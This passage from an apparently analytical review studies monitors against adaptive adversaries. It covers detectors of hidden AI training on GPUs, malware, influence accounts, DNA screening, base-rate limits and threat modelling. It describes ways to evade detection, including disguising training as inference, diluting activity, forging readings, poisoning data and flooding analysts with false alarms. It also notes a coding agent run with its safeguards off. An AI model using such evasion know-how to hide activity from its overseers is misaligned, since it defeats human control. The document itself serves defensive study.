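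In each of the contest's five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari devised disguises aimed at the current detector's weaknesses, then retrained the detector on examples of them. This produced 20 families of disguise. Some kept the chip less busy, some mixed training into inference, and some spread training over several chips. In the last round, the evader also knew the detector's internal workings.

After retraining, the detector recognised every disguise it had trained on. To find out whether it had learned anything more general, Rahman and Tajdari withheld one family of disguises at a time. They trained the detector on ordinary work and on the other disguises from the same and earlier rounds, then tested it on the withheld family. The table gives the lowest and highest detection rates in each round.

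| Round and type of disguise | Detector that has seen no disguises | Detector hardened in earlier rounds only | Detector hardened on all but the withheld family |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Changing how busy the chip is | 6–96% | none yet | 59–100% |
| 2. Using less memory, imitating other work | 0–91% | 20–95% | 80–100% |
| 3. Passing training off as inference | 52–60% | 48–57% | 87–100% |
| 4. Combinations, on a single GPU | 19–100% | 83–100% | 98–100% |
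| 4. Spreading training over several GPUs | 72–100% | 71–100% | 100% |
| 5. Evader knows the detector's workings | not tested | 6–100% | 43–87% |

The encouraging results for withheld families come from a test that favours the monitor, because the detector has already trained on other disguises from the same round. A monitor facing the first disguise of a new kind would have no such examples. The detector hardened only in earlier rounds is closer to that position, and its results are mixed. In round three, after two rounds of hardening, it caught 48 to 57 per cent of the new disguises, no better than the 52 to 60 per cent caught by the detector that had never seen a disguise. Three rounds of hardening did not help against training spread over several GPUs, but they raised the lowest detection rate against round four's single-GPU disguises from 19 to 83 per cent.

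The improvement from round one to round four is also partly due to weaker disguises. In round four, even the detector trained without any disguised examples caught two of the three single-GPU families every time.

Round five had only two families, so each result shows how well training on one prepared the detector for the other. The detector caught 87 per cent of one family and 43 per cent of the other. The family it caught less often used training that adjusted only a small part of the model and was heavily diluted, which left hardly any trace in the readings.

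### The energy cost of training

Rahman and Tajdari expect evaders to face a physical limit. Inference needs only a *forward pass*, in which the model processes its input. Training adds a *backward pass*, which calculates how to adjust the model's numbers and takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. Training therefore uses about three times as much energy as inference on the same data. An evader can spread that energy use over time or do less training, but updating the model still requires the extra energy of a backward pass.

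Suppose that one batch of data in 20 is for training and the other 19 are for inference. If an inference batch takes one unit of energy and a training batch takes three, the 20 batches take 22 units. That is only 10 per cent more than pure inference would take, so the training is hard to detect. But the same energy would have been enough for about seven batches of undisguised training, so a run that would have taken three months now takes 22 months.

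A company with real customers loses less than this, because it would have done most of the inference anyway. A monitor that does not know how many requests the company served also cannot tell whether a 10 per cent rise in energy use comes from a hidden run or from 10 per cent more customers. The energy limit therefore slows a hidden run more reliably than it exposes one. The version of the detector that Rahman and Tajdari propose to deploy uses patterns over time to separate training from inference. It does not use absolute power levels, partly because an evader could imitate them.

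A separate test on one GPU model covered 286 configurations without any training. In 101 of them, the number of calculations per unit of data moved fell within the range typical of training, so a simple threshold on that measure would not work either.

Some disguises create new traces elsewhere. On one desktop computer, Rahman and Tajdari compared the GPU's own power readings with the electricity drawn at the wall socket. During ordinary AI and scientific work, the rest of the computer used 68 to 80 watts. Four families of disguise kept the computer's main processor so busy that this figure rose to between 180 and 230 watts. The GPU's readings do not include the extra power, but a cheap plug-in meter can detect it.

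### Whether monitors have the advantage

Rahman and Tajdari conclude that defenders are "structurally favored", above all when training uses several GPUs. Multi-GPU training matters most for limits on AI development because large training runs need many chips. However, they tested at most eight GPUs in a single machine, and the largest runs use thousands.

Rahman and Tajdari's conclusion also requires readings that nobody can falsify. A customer who rents GPUs controls only the software running on them, so the company that owns the machines can collect the readings itself. But an owner hiding training from a government inspector could send false ones. To prevent this, Rahman and Tajdari call for hardware that protects the readings at their source, signs them on the way to the inspector and ensures that nobody has replaced the monitoring program. Without such hardware, even a perfectly accurate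 detector could miss an owner who falsifies the readings, and they leave open whether anyone can build it well enough.

The false-positive rate was 3.06 per cent. At that rate, if the detector judged every 30-second stretch separately, a GPU that did no training would trigger about 88 false alarms a day. A monitor could wait for several alarms in a row, but this helps less if the same harmless program keeps causing them. The detection rates for individual rounds come without matching false-positive rates, so part of the gain from hardening could be due to the detector raising alarms more readily. The collection also lacked some common harmless work, such as serving many users at once.

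Finally, Rahman and Tajdari created both the disguises and the detector, and they updated the detector last in every round. They did not test evaders who write their own low-level code for the chips, and they left it to later work to measure how much speed an evader with inside knowledge would lose. They have published the code for their disguises and invited others to defeat the detector, which would be a fairer test than more rounds against themselves.

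### Malware that changed until it survived

In *Whetstones* (Luo, 2026), the attacker moved last. Luo built a malicious program and a detector and ran them against each other on isolated virtual machines. The program had to explore the machine, stay on it and send out data. The detector shut down whatever it recognised, so Luo could measure a variant's success by how long it survived and how many tasks it completed.

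The original program had completed its tasks unnoticed on a machine running four security products. Luo's anomaly detector, which also checks the timing of actions, caught it 93 per cent of the time. The paper's headline false-positive rate is 3.84 per cent, measured on new machines after the detector adjusted to them. But a later comparison lists the full detector with a false-positive rate of 24.7 per cent at the same 93 per cent detection rate.

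Luo then varied the program. Every variant survived rules for known attacks without raising an alarm, so none had an advantage over the rest. Luo next used a search for suspicious files and patrols that looked for machine-like timing, and none of the nine variants in that round survived. After another round, Luo allowed more of the program's traits to change and tested eight variants in three ten-minute runs each. Six survived none of their runs, and one survived two. The last survived all three, completing its tasks and escaping all six patrols each time.

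The surviving variant combined changes to its timing with changes to what it left on disk. The eight variants look like a planned experiment that tried changes separately and then together, although Luo calls the process blind selection. Luo had already analysed where the detector was weak, so a real attacker without that knowledge might have needed far more attempts.

The patrols also used only part of what the detector can do. In a separate experiment, Luo made the program's timing irregular without changing its average pace. This defeated the timing check and did not slow the program down, as Luo had earlier expected hiding to do. But around 9 per cent of the program's actions still looked abnormal, compared with 2.7 per cent of harmless ones. One abnormal action means little, but the whole test produced about 32, where harmless activity would have produced about ten. The probability of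 a difference that large arising by chance was less than one in 100 million. Luo concedes that a program that also imitated the normal mix of commands would leave a weaker trace.

The detector performed unevenly on other people's data. Luo tested it on records of three attacks that testers had staged on a network of Windows computers without trying to beat this detector. It recognised about 82 per cent of the malicious events in the most conspicuous attack. In the attack that most resembled ordinary use, it recognised 42 per cent on one computer and 23 per cent on another. A week after the period covered by its training data, drift alone had raised the false-positive rate from zero to between 5 and 24 per cent.

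Luo nevertheless thinks defenders have the advantage, because they can train on stored records as often as they like, while an attacker has to try each new variant on a live system and may be caught. This is a good argument when attackers can learn only by testing variants on the live system. It does not apply to an attacker who can buy the same security product and experiment on it privately, or who has stolen the detector, as in Rahman and Tajdari's fifth round.

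The study does not show whether Luo's detector could have recovered. The file search deleted some of the surviving program's files, but the program kept running without them. Luo has planned a further check for such cases but has not tested it against this program. One person built both sides, and three ten-minute runs are limited evidence for a claim about evolution.

### Simulated influence accounts

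Governments sometimes run networks of social media accounts that pose as ordinary people. In *Co-Evolving Behavioral Agents and Detectors for Adaptive Information Operations*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) studied 20 such campaigns that Twitter exposed between 2018 and 2021. They used 12 for training and kept eight for testing.

The researchers built simulated accounts from the training campaigns. Each simulated account chooses the emotion of its next post, whether to write or retweet, and how long to wait, and a language model writes the text. The detector reads an account's history post by post and decides after each post whether to flag the account, clear it or keep watching. The accounts and the detector then take turns learning from each other.

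Tian and Rizoiu ran ten of these contests. The accounts differed in their starting habits and in whether they tried to avoid detection, attract reactions or do both. In one contest, the accounts did not adapt. The researchers ranked the resulting accounts by how often the detectors missed them, then trained a final detector on all ten kinds, from easiest to hardest to detect.

The final detector missed 15 per cent of the adaptive accounts, whereas one trained only on the archived campaigns missed 43 per cent. But the final detector had trained against those same attackers. For a harder test, Tian and Rizoiu froze each detector and let new attackers train against it for a fixed number of steps.

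| What the detector trained on | Share of new attackers it missed |
|---|---|
| Archived campaigns only | 52–81% |
| One kind of adaptive opponent | 31–64% |
| Ten kinds of opponent, in random order | 26–37% |
| Ten kinds of opponent, from easiest to hardest | 18–23% |

The ranges cover attackers with three different starting habits. The detector hardened against one kind of opponent missed 31 per cent of new attackers that began with the same habits as that opponent, and 41 and 64 per cent of the other two groups. Training against varied opponents made the detector's performance depend much less on the attacker's starting habits. All four detectors had similar false-positive rates in an earlier test, between 10 and 13 per cent, so the difference is probably not due to some of them raising more alarms overall.

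The new attackers trained against the final detector, which makes this better evidence than a test against old attackers. They raised its miss rate by six to eight percentage points in 100 training steps. The training stopped there, but a patient attacker could continue.

The final detector had an F1 score of 0.81 on real campaigns by states absent from the training data, compared with 0.62 for the one trained on archives alone. An existing detector that uses links between accounts, without any hardening, scored 0.79, and the 0.02 difference from the final detector is smaller than the variation between training runs. Looking at how accounts are connected therefore worked about as well on these campaigns as training against simulated opponents.

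Hardening helped most with accounts that Tian and Rizoiu attribute to Russian military intelligence. These accounts sent most of their posts through Twitter's own website and rarely retweeted, unlike the fast, repetitive accounts in many older campaigns. At a false-positive rate of 10 per cent, the detector trained on archives found 42 per cent of them and the hardened detector found 73 per cent.

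The study also tested whether hiding conflicts with an influence campaign's purpose. Accounts rewarded only for attracting reactions learned to retweet quickly and emotionally, and an ordinary detector's score for spotting them rose from 0.73 to 0.92. This supports the view that a threat cannot both work well and stay hidden, but the conflict was not absolute. Accounts that learned to attract reactions before they learned to hide kept a lead of about 19 predicted reactions per post over accounts that copied past campaigns. Those with other starting habits led by only about three.

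A model predicted all those reactions, and a human operator has many more options than emotion, post type and timing. The archives also contain only campaigns that Twitter caught. A false-positive rate of 10 per cent would be far too high for a platform with millions of ordinary users.

### Screening orders for DNA

Companies that make custom DNA use software to check whether a requested sequence encodes a dangerous protein. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, tested whether freely available AI design programs could alter such proteins enough for the software to miss them. They found that existing screening tools could not reliably detect the altered versions, and helped develop and distribute an update.

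The test covered about 76,000 variants of 72 harmful proteins, according to Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*. Before the update, the software flagged nearly all the original proteins but missed many of the variants. One tool recognised only about 23 per cent of them, according to eWeek's *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens*.

eWeek reports that the updated tools detected an average of 72 per cent of variants, while *Red-teaming as an imperative for strengthening synthetic nucleic acid screening* reports 97 per cent. The higher figure covers the variants that computer predictions rated most likely to keep their function, and the lower one probably covers a wider group. A variant that no longer works is harmless, so the 97 per cent is more relevant if the predictions are right. Nobody made the proteins in a laboratory, so it is unclear whether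 the roughly 3 per cent that the tools missed would work.

A detection rate measured on the variants that prompted an update does not show how the software will handle a different change. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, a later study by the same group, tested a further alteration on four tools that had recently been updated against AI-designed variants. Two detected the altered sequences robustly without more changes. The other two needed another upgrade, which improved their performance.

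In both studies, researchers found the weakness and told the software makers before any known attacker had used it, which gave the makers a chance to respond first. Such warnings do not help when a company does no screening, and eWeek reports that some DNA suppliers still do not check their orders.

### When hardening carried over

Variety in training was the clearest reason that hardened detectors succeeded. Tian and Rizoiu tested their detectors against new attackers with the same three starting habits and the same time to learn, and the detectors trained on ten kinds of opponent missed far fewer than the one trained on a single kind. Hardening also worked better when the next disguise was of the same general type as known ones, which explains much of the difference between Rahman and Tajdari's results on withheld families and their results on a whole new round. It was more useful when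 the adversary had to give up something to escape detection, such as months of training time.

Hardening carried over poorly when the attacker found a kind of disguise missing from the training examples, or could study the detector closely. Luo's program also shows that some changes have no downside for an attacker. A monitor can keep outsiders from studying its detector and limit how often they test it. It has less control over whether its training examples represent the next disguise, but it can pay independent testers to look for new ones and add sensors that the same disguise would not affect.

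Even a monitor that retrains quickly needs labelled examples of the disguises that beat it. Rahman and Tajdari gave their detector an example of every such disguise, and Wittmann and colleagues supplied examples to the makers of DNA-screening software. A real adversary does not provide them, and when a disguise works, the monitor usually records the threat as harmless.

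## False alarms and lost time when threats are rare

A monitor that raises an alarm on weaker evidence catches more hidden threats but also flags more harmless cases. When real threats are rare, false alarms can outnumber true ones by hundreds to one. Sceptics conclude that a detector sensitive enough to catch a well-hidden threat is useless in practice. Optimists reply that investigators only need an alarm to show them where to look next, and that a monitor can wait for more evidence before it acts. However, some threats grow during the wait.

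### The base-rate argument

Suppose a company's network produces 1,000,000 events a day, of which 10 belong to attacks. A detector catches 99 per cent of the attack events and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the harmless ones. Each day it raises about 10 true alarms and 1,000 false ones, so an analyst who opens an alarm has about a 1 per cent chance of finding an attack.

If $b$ is the base rate, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-positive rate, the share of alarms that are true is

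$$\frac{bd}{bd+(1-b)f}$$

The false-positive rate has to fall to about 1 in 100,000 for half of the alarms to be true. Raising the detection rate hardly helps, because it is already close to its maximum.

| False-positive rate | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are true, 99% detection | Share of alarms that are true, 50% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.05% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1% | 0.5% |
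| 0.01% | 100 | 9% | 5% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 50% | 33% |

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) considers a small site with a couple of dozen users, one security officer and two attempted intrusions a day. A detector with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 would be right in 66 per cent of its alarms if it caught every intrusion, and in 58 per cent if it caught 70 per cent of them. With a rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2 per cent of alarms would be true.

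Axelsson then looked at published tests, in which every anomaly detector had a false-positive rate at least ten times too high. The best signature-based detectors came close to what he required. Those tests are more than 25 years old, but he expected the problem to get worse, because faster computers produce more records and intrusions were unlikely to increase as quickly.

Concealment makes the problem harder. The likelihood ratio of an alarm, $d/f$, is an average of the likelihood ratios of the observations that trigger it, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. For half of the alarms in the example to be true, an alarm must be about 100,000 times as likely for an attack event as for a harmless one. If attackers disguise themselves so well that no observation has a ratio above 100, at most about one alarm in 1,000 will be true, whatever the monitor's threshold.

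Still, a monitor can be worth using even when fewer than half of its alarms are true. If checking an alarm costs $20, the 1,010 alarms in the example cost about $20,000 a day, or $2,000 for each attack event found. A bank might be willing to pay that, but a small charity could not.

The base rate also depends on what the monitor counts. Suppose the million events come from 1,000 users and all 10 attack events come from one stolen account. If a detector judges each user's whole day, one case in 1,000 is an attack, so a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000 is low enough for half of its alarms to be true. Axelsson accepted that his assumption of isolated events fits less well when an intruder uses someone else's identity for a long time. Judging whole days helps less when an attacker spreads the attack over several accounts.

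### Searching data for terrorists

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the base-rate argument became part of a political dispute over whether US agencies should search personal records for signs of terrorism. *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining* (Jonas and Harper, 2006) argued against such searches. Jonas was an engineer at IBM, and Harper worked at the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation.

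Jonas and Harper do not object to starting with a known suspect and following the links to other people. The authorities already knew that two of the September 11 hijackers had ties to al-Qaeda. Both men had obtained driving licences under their real names, and one was in the San Diego telephone directory. Other hijackers shared addresses, telephone numbers and a credit card. Jonas and Harper believe a serious search for the two men could have derailed the plot, though they admit this is easy to say afterwards.

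They objected to searching everyone's records for patterns that might predict terrorism. Credit card companies can learn from thousands of known frauds a year, but major terrorist attacks happen every few years and differ from each other. If the government looked for anything unusual instead, terrorists could escape detection by acting as normally as possible. The false alarms would also be overwhelming. In an example they take from the law professor Jeffrey Rosen, a 99 per cent accurate system searches nearly 300 million people for the 19 hijackers and flags about 3 million.

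Jonas and Harper also describe a real attempt by Hank Asher, who owned a data company. Shortly after the attacks, he searched for people in America with characteristics, including ethnicity and religion, that he thought might suggest ties to terrorism. His list of the 1,200 people he considered most dangerous included five of the hijackers. Jonas and Harper call this a false-positive rate of more than 99 per cent, meaning that almost everyone on the list was innocent.

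Asher's list wrongly flagged only about 0.0004 per cent of the country's innocent people. Hijackers were roughly 66,000 times as common on the list as in the population, but more than 99 per cent of the people on it were not hijackers. Even this result overstates how well the method works, because Asher made the list when the attackers and their methods were already known. Because of his criteria, the false suspicion also fell on Muslims.

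Kim Taipale, who ran a research centre on technology and security policy, defended data mining before a US Senate committee. Taipale (2007), in *The Privacy Implications of Government Data Mining Programs*, accepts that a single search would produce mostly false alarms. In his example, a 99.9 per cent accurate search of 300 million people, including 3,000 terrorists, flags 2,997 of the terrorists and about 300,000 innocent people. But he argues that critics wrongly assume the system would act on this first result. In his view, a sensible system would start with a check that takes few resources, on a group at higher risk, then apply more accurate checks that take more resources only to the people it had flagged.

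If a second check keeps 90 per cent of the terrorists flagged in Taipale's example and clears 99 per cent of the innocent people, about 2,700 terrorists and 3,000 innocent people remain, so nearly half of the people still flagged are terrorists. The second check helps this much only if it makes different mistakes from the first. If the same things that made innocent people look suspicious the first time also mislead the second check, and it clears only half of them, 150,000 innocent people remain. The result depends just as much on the assumed number of terrorists. With 19 instead of 3,000, even a second check that clears 99 per cent of the innocent people leaves about 17 terrorists among 3,000 innocent people.

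When screening is done in stages, a terrorist cleared by the first check is not examined by later ones. Taipale suggests finding such people through their links to those whom later checks identify. This may work for a group but not for someone acting alone. He also responds to the objection that examples are scarce by proposing to search for more common preparatory acts, such as identity theft and weapons purchases. The research he cites used model systems, and he concedes that real ones need more study.

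In *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008), a committee of the US National Research Council, which advises the government on science, concluded that automatic identification of terrorists is not feasible, but that pattern searches can help people decide where to send scarce investigators. The committee said that no arrest, search or denial of rights should be based on a pattern match alone. It also explained why success in detecting fraud does not carry over to terrorism. A bank can usually clear up a false alarm by contacting the customer, and it often learns which payments were fraudulent, whereas investigators rarely learn for certain who in a database is a terrorist.

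The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Taipale points out that Jonas himself had called data mining "quite useful" for deciding which people with expired visas to investigate first. The government already has a reason to investigate everyone in that group, and data mining only sets the order. The two sides still disagree about searches that start with people the government has no such reason to investigate, and there is little public evidence on how well those searches work. In written answers to the Senate, Harper (2007) said that secrecy made it difficult to tell which programmes used data mining, let alone whether it was effective.

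### Alarm loads and deliberate false alarms

In computer security, harmless activity can quickly add to the load of alerts. The Hacker News' *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (2026) reports a security provider's review of 16.9 million alerts, about 73,000 of which came from its customers' own use of AI tools. Of those 73,000, 94.1 per cent were noise, 5.8 per cent pointed to genuine risks, such as an AI coding agent running with its safeguards switched off, and 0.02 per cent were real attacks. That is about 15 attacks, with some 4,700 harmless alerts for each one.

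The number of AI-related alerts rose by 685 per cent between February and June 2026. Coding agents run commands, read stored passwords and open network connections, much as an intruder does early in an attack. As more employees use these agents, such actions become weaker evidence of an intrusion, so intruders become harder to detect even if they behave as before. The provider that reviewed the alerts decided for itself which were noise. The figures cover only 0.43 per cent of the alerts it reviewed, so they do not show how many of the others were false.

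People who see too many false alarms stop taking alarms seriously, which is often called *alarm fatigue*. Axelsson found no experiments on this in computer security, but research on power stations, paper mills and other plants suggested that most operators lose faith in a device by the time half its alarms are false. An adversary can benefit from this without causing any alarms. Axelsson repeats advice from 1948 that a burglar should tackle an alarm system during normal working hours, when the staff are more used to false alarms.

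An adversary can gain more from false alarms by causing them on purpose. Suppose analysts have time to check 50 alarms a day, and the detector raises exactly 50, one of them real. If the adversary triggers 950 more and the analysts choose which to check at random, their chance of checking the real one falls from 100 to 5 per cent. The analysts could raise the detector's threshold to reduce the load, but it would then miss weaker traces of the real attack. If they label the false alarms as harmless and retrain the detector on them, it may learn to ignore the real attack too.

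Flooding has a drawback for the adversary, because a sudden jump in alarms shows that something is happening. If the monitor can tell that the 950 alarms have a common source, it can investigate them together. It can also assign some analysts to other kinds of alarms, so that a flood of one kind does not occupy everyone.

*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* studies rules for how long to wait before responding to an alarm when few users are hackers. Waiting lets the monitor collect more evidence, which is the idea behind sequential detection.

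### How long a monitor has to wait

In *sequential detection*, the monitor receives observations one at a time and tries to detect a change from harmless activity to a threat as soon as possible. A common method is to keep a running total of the logarithm of each observation's likelihood ratio, so evidence of a threat raises the total and evidence of harmless activity lowers it. The monitor resets the total to zero whenever it falls below zero, so that a long quiet period does not delay detection of a later attack. It raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold $h$.

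While activity is harmless, false alarms are on average at least $e^h$ observations apart. A monitor that wants an average of $\gamma$ observations between them can therefore set $h$ to $\ln\gamma$. Once a threat begins, the total rises on average by $D$ per observation, where $D$ is the relative entropy between threatening and harmless activity. The time to detection is then roughly

$$\text{delay}\approx\frac{\ln\gamma}{D}$$

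If $D$ is 0.1 and the monitor is set to allow one false alarm in 10,000 observations, the delay is about 92 observations. Making false alarms ten times rarer lengthens the delay to only 115, so a monitor that can wait somewhat longer can greatly reduce its false alarms. But if a disguise halves the information in each observation, the original delay doubles from 92 observations to 184.

Dilution, or acting less often, has a stronger effect. The reasoning behind the square-root law implies that an adversary who acts a tenth as often stays hidden about 100 times as long, and so completes about ten times as many harmful acts before the alarm.

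The formula assumes that the observations are independent, the threat continues, and the monitor knows what threatening and ordinary activity look like. For an emerging threat, the monitor has to guess what threatening activity looks like, and a bad guess lengthens the delay. A threat that consists of one act may be over before the second observation.

### Threats that double

A threat that grows, such as an epidemic, eventually produces a stronger signal without any help from the monitor. If a disease doubles at regular intervals and the detector needs a certain amount of virus to notice it, a tenfold weaker signal delays detection by

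$$\log_2 10\approx 3.3$$

doublings. With a doubling time of three days, that is about ten days. The delay may sound modest, but ten times as many people have caught the disease by then.

Monitoring sewage for unknown viruses is an example. Most sewage tests look for a known virus. *Metagenomic sequencing* reads fragments of all the genetic material in a sample, so it can in principle detect a virus nobody has seen before. But in one large American programme, human viruses account for only about 1 in 10,000 sequences, and most of the rest come from bacteria.

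Grimm, Kaufman and colleagues, in *Inferring the sensitivity of wastewater metagenomic sequencing for early detection of viruses*, compared sequencing data from four studies with estimates of how many people were infected. In a week when 1 per cent of the population caught SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, it made up between $3.8\times10^{-10}$ and $2.4\times10^{-7}$ of the sequences, depending on the study. The American programme typically reads about a billion sequence pairs per sample, according to SecureBio's *Scaling a robust approach to pathogen early warning*. At that depth, a sample would contain between less than one and about 240 pairs from the virus.

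The source of a sample also affects how much sequencing is needed to detect a virus. *Metagenomic sequencing of composite airplane wastewater for surveillance of emerging viruses* (McLaren, 2026) compared waste from aircraft at Boston's airport with sewage from a nearby treatment plant. Human viruses were typically 13 times as common in the aircraft waste, probably because it contained fewer sewer bacteria. McLaren estimates that if one person in 1,000 were infected with SARS-CoV-2, detection would take about $1,000 of sequencing for a city sample and about $75 for an aircraft sample. The comparison covers only four days at one airport. Aircraft samples also contain waste from fewer people, so they may miss a rare infection.

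The table converts these differences into time, for a disease that doubles every three days and a fixed amount of sequencing.

| Difference in signal | Factor | Doublings | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenfold weaker signal | 10 | 3.3 | 10 |
| Aircraft waste compared with city sewage | 13 | 3.7 | 11 |
| Highest compared with lowest study of SARS-CoV-2 | about 630 | 9.3 | 28 |

The influenza estimate is less encouraging. For a virus that reaches sewage in amounts similar to influenza A, *Scaling the NAO's Stealth Pathogen Early Warning System* estimates that it would typically take three large sequencing runs a week to flag the virus before about 2 per cent of the monitored people had caught it. In a city of a million, that is 20,000 people. If the outbreak began somewhere without monitoring, the number of people infected worldwide could be much higher.

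Laboratories can strengthen the signal by using molecular probes to pull out chosen viruses before sequencing. Grimm, Kaufman and colleagues estimate that this makes it 24 to 29 times cheaper to detect a virus before 0.01 per cent of people have been infected. But probes miss a virus that does not match any of them, just as signatures miss a new attack.

Sewage monitoring does better with known viruses. *Wastewater Surveillance as an Event Detection System*, which covers SARS-CoV-2 in 281 US counties, found that sewage signalled outbreaks four to six days before case counts did. The monitoring detected 84 per cent of epidemic peaks, and 70 per cent of its peak alarms were correct. The share of correct alarms was this high partly because epidemic peaks are common. A search for a new pandemic virus, which may appear once in several decades, is unlikely to match it.

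However, false alarms are less harmful here than in a search for terrorists. SecureBio's software flags sequences that show signs of genetic engineering, and staff then examine the surrounding sequence. Dismissing a false alarm at this stage takes time and computing, but nobody comes under suspicion. The monitoring program can therefore tolerate many more false alarms, as long as staff check them before warning the public.

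### When a delay is tolerable

Whether a delay is tolerable depends on what can still be done when the alarm comes. Suppose a health department can trace the contacts of at most 1,000 infected people and needs six days to organise. If the number of cases doubles every three days, it quadruples in that time, so the alarm has to come by the 250th case. A detector that raises the alarm at 100 cases is early enough, but one with a tenfold weaker signal raises it at 1,000, and there will be 4,000 cases by the time tracing starts.

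Slow decisions can waste the time that a good detector gains. The proposed US programme Biothreat Radar would detect new pathogens within 24 hours of sampling. In 24 hours, cases of a disease that doubles every three days grow by 26 per cent. If officials then take a week to decide what the result means, cases grow fivefold during that week. The Center for Health Security's *Why Metagenomic Surveillance Requires Investment in Decision-making Support, Not Just Technology* (2026) quotes an interviewee who says the technology is already ahead of health agencies' resources and expertise.

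The harm from slow detection is easier to calculate when a threat does steady damage. A fraud that takes $1,000 a day costs twice as much if detection takes twice as long, and a bank may be able to absorb the loss or recover the money. The harm from espionage is harder to calculate because the most valuable file may be the first one the spy copies.

American agencies believe that the Volt Typhoon intruders are waiting for a crisis. Intruders like these may do little harm for years. If a monitor takes six months to find them and the crisis comes in the seventh, the delay matters little, but the monitor's operators must decide how many false alarms to accept without knowing when the crisis will come.

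## What a monitoring system would have to show to be called robust

A claim that a monitoring system is robust must specify the opponent and the test, or nobody can check it. For example, a fraud detector may withstand thieves who can only guess at its rules but fail against a former employee who knows them.

### Stating the threat model

A *threat model* describes what the adversary knows, can change and wants, and how much money and time it has. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a classification of attacks published by the US standards institute NIST, provides terms for all of these except money and time, which a monitoring system's threat model has to add. An attacker's knowledge ranges from *black-box*, where the attacker can at most submit cases and see the verdicts, to *white-box*, where the attacker knows the model and its training data in full.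 Attackers may control the cases they submit, the training data or the program code. They may want the detector to miss something, to become useless to its owner or to reveal private information.

A bank might assume that a fraudster knows which features its detector uses but not the threshold, and wants to take $500,000 within a year. It might also assume that the fraudster can open 1,000 accounts and spend $50,000 but cannot alter the bank's records. Testers can play that role and report whether they succeeded. But a real opponent may do something the bank's assumptions leave out. *The Limitations of Deep Learning Methods in Realistic Adversarial Settings* (Kaya, 2023) describes an attack that slows down models designed to save time on easy cases. A test that counts only wrong verdicts could miss this attack.

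A threat model can also assume that the attacker has more knowledge or access than is realistic. Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) argue in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* that researchers reject useful defences because they test them against implausible opponents. They examine a published attack on a hospital system that flags staff for opening patient records inappropriately. The attack assumes that a doctor or nurse knows the detector's inner workings and hides one forbidden request behind others. Eykholt and colleagues question how a nurse would get hold of the detector. The covering requests always escaped detection when the attacker had the whole week's log of about 82,000 requests, but only 25 per cent of the time when the attacker had part of it.

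One experiment measured how easily an attacker's preparations can be detected. A white-box attack on a hardened image model needed about 21 queries on average to find an alteration that fooled it. Because the queries were so alike, a simple program that stored the last 50 caught the attacker first in 93 of 100 trials. When the attacker put 35 rounds of unrelated images between probes, the program still caught the attacker first in 75 trials. With longer gaps, the attacker almost always succeeded. Queries spread across several cooperating accounts would also be harder to detect.

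This critique is convincing when the attacker has to probe the live system, but less so when the attacker can build a copy. Researchers found that the email-security company Proofpoint was including its model's scores in the headers of scanned emails. They used the scores to train a copy, which they could then attack in private.

Real attackers often use simpler methods. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages had marked as uncertain. In 100 of them, someone had tried to deceive the detector with basic image editing such as cropping and blurring. The best disguises may be missing from the sample, because a page that fooled the detector completely would not have been marked as uncertain. A monitor's evaluation should therefore report separate results for a plausible attacker and for one with full knowledge of the system.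 The difference shows how much the system depends on secrecy.

### Readings the adversary cannot forge

In 2018 two people deceived a Chinese facial-recognition system without appearing before its camera. According to Eykholt and colleagues, the fraudsters made lifelike images from photographs and fed them to the system through a phone altered to bypass the camera. They then issued fake tax invoices through a shell company. Better face recognition would still not have established whether a camera had taken the picture.

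Suppose a detector catches a share $d$ of threats when its readings are genuine and has a false-positive rate of $f$. If a share $\varphi$ of threats can replace their readings with ones copied from harmless activity, the detection rate is

$$(1-\varphi)\,d+\varphi f$$

If $d$ is 99 per cent, $f$ is 0.1 per cent and 30 per cent of threats have forged readings, the detection rate is about 69 per cent. A detector that made no mistakes on genuine readings would raise it only to 70 per cent.

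Testers can check whether a monitoring system catches false readings by inserting some at each point between the sensor and the detector. Digital signatures, which Rahman and Tajdari want for GPU readings, show that nobody changed a reading on the way, but not that the sensor measured the right thing. For example, a camera pointed at a photograph will still sign the image it takes. Detecting this kind of deception requires an independent measurement, such as one from the plug-in meter that revealed the extra power used by some disguised training.

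A monitoring system is not robust just because its model uses several kinds of data. Vassilev and colleagues report that altering one kind can defeat such a model even when the others still contain the correct information. Testers should therefore falsify each kind of data in turn and leave the rest unaltered.

### Protecting the training data

*Poisoning* means corrupting the data a detector learns from. In an early example, researchers trained a spam filter on spam that contained long runs of words from legitimate mail, and the filter began to block legitimate messages. According to Vassilev and colleagues, such general damage usually shows up in ordinary accuracy figures.

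Poisoning that protects only one kind of threat is much harder to notice. Systems that detect attacks on industrial plants often retrain on recent readings, because normal readings drift as equipment ages. An attacker who can imitate faulty sensors during retraining can make a later attack look normal. Antivirus companies face a related problem, because attackers can submit files to the services where the companies collect training examples.

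One defence divides the training data into separate parts, trains a model on each and lets the models vote. A corrupted record then affects only one model. If 71 of 101 models vote that a case is a threat, an attacker has to change 21 votes to reverse the verdict, so 20 corrupted records cannot do it. Such guarantees are rare in machine learning. However, each model is trained on only about 1 per cent of the data, so if the data contains 60 confirmed threats, many of the models will have no examples of a threat to learn from.

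Testers can add corrupted records to a copy of the training data and count how many it takes to get a chosen threat past the retrained detector. This tests only the corruptions they think of. Vassilev and colleagues cite a proof that no defence works in general against poisoning aimed at a subgroup of cases, so they also recommend restricting access to the data and recording where each item came from.

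### Planted threats at airports

A monitor's records do not show what it missed. One solution is to plant test cases, because whoever plants them knows the right answer. Many airports use *threat image projection*, in which software inserts an X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife into the image of a passenger's bag and records whether the screener reports it.

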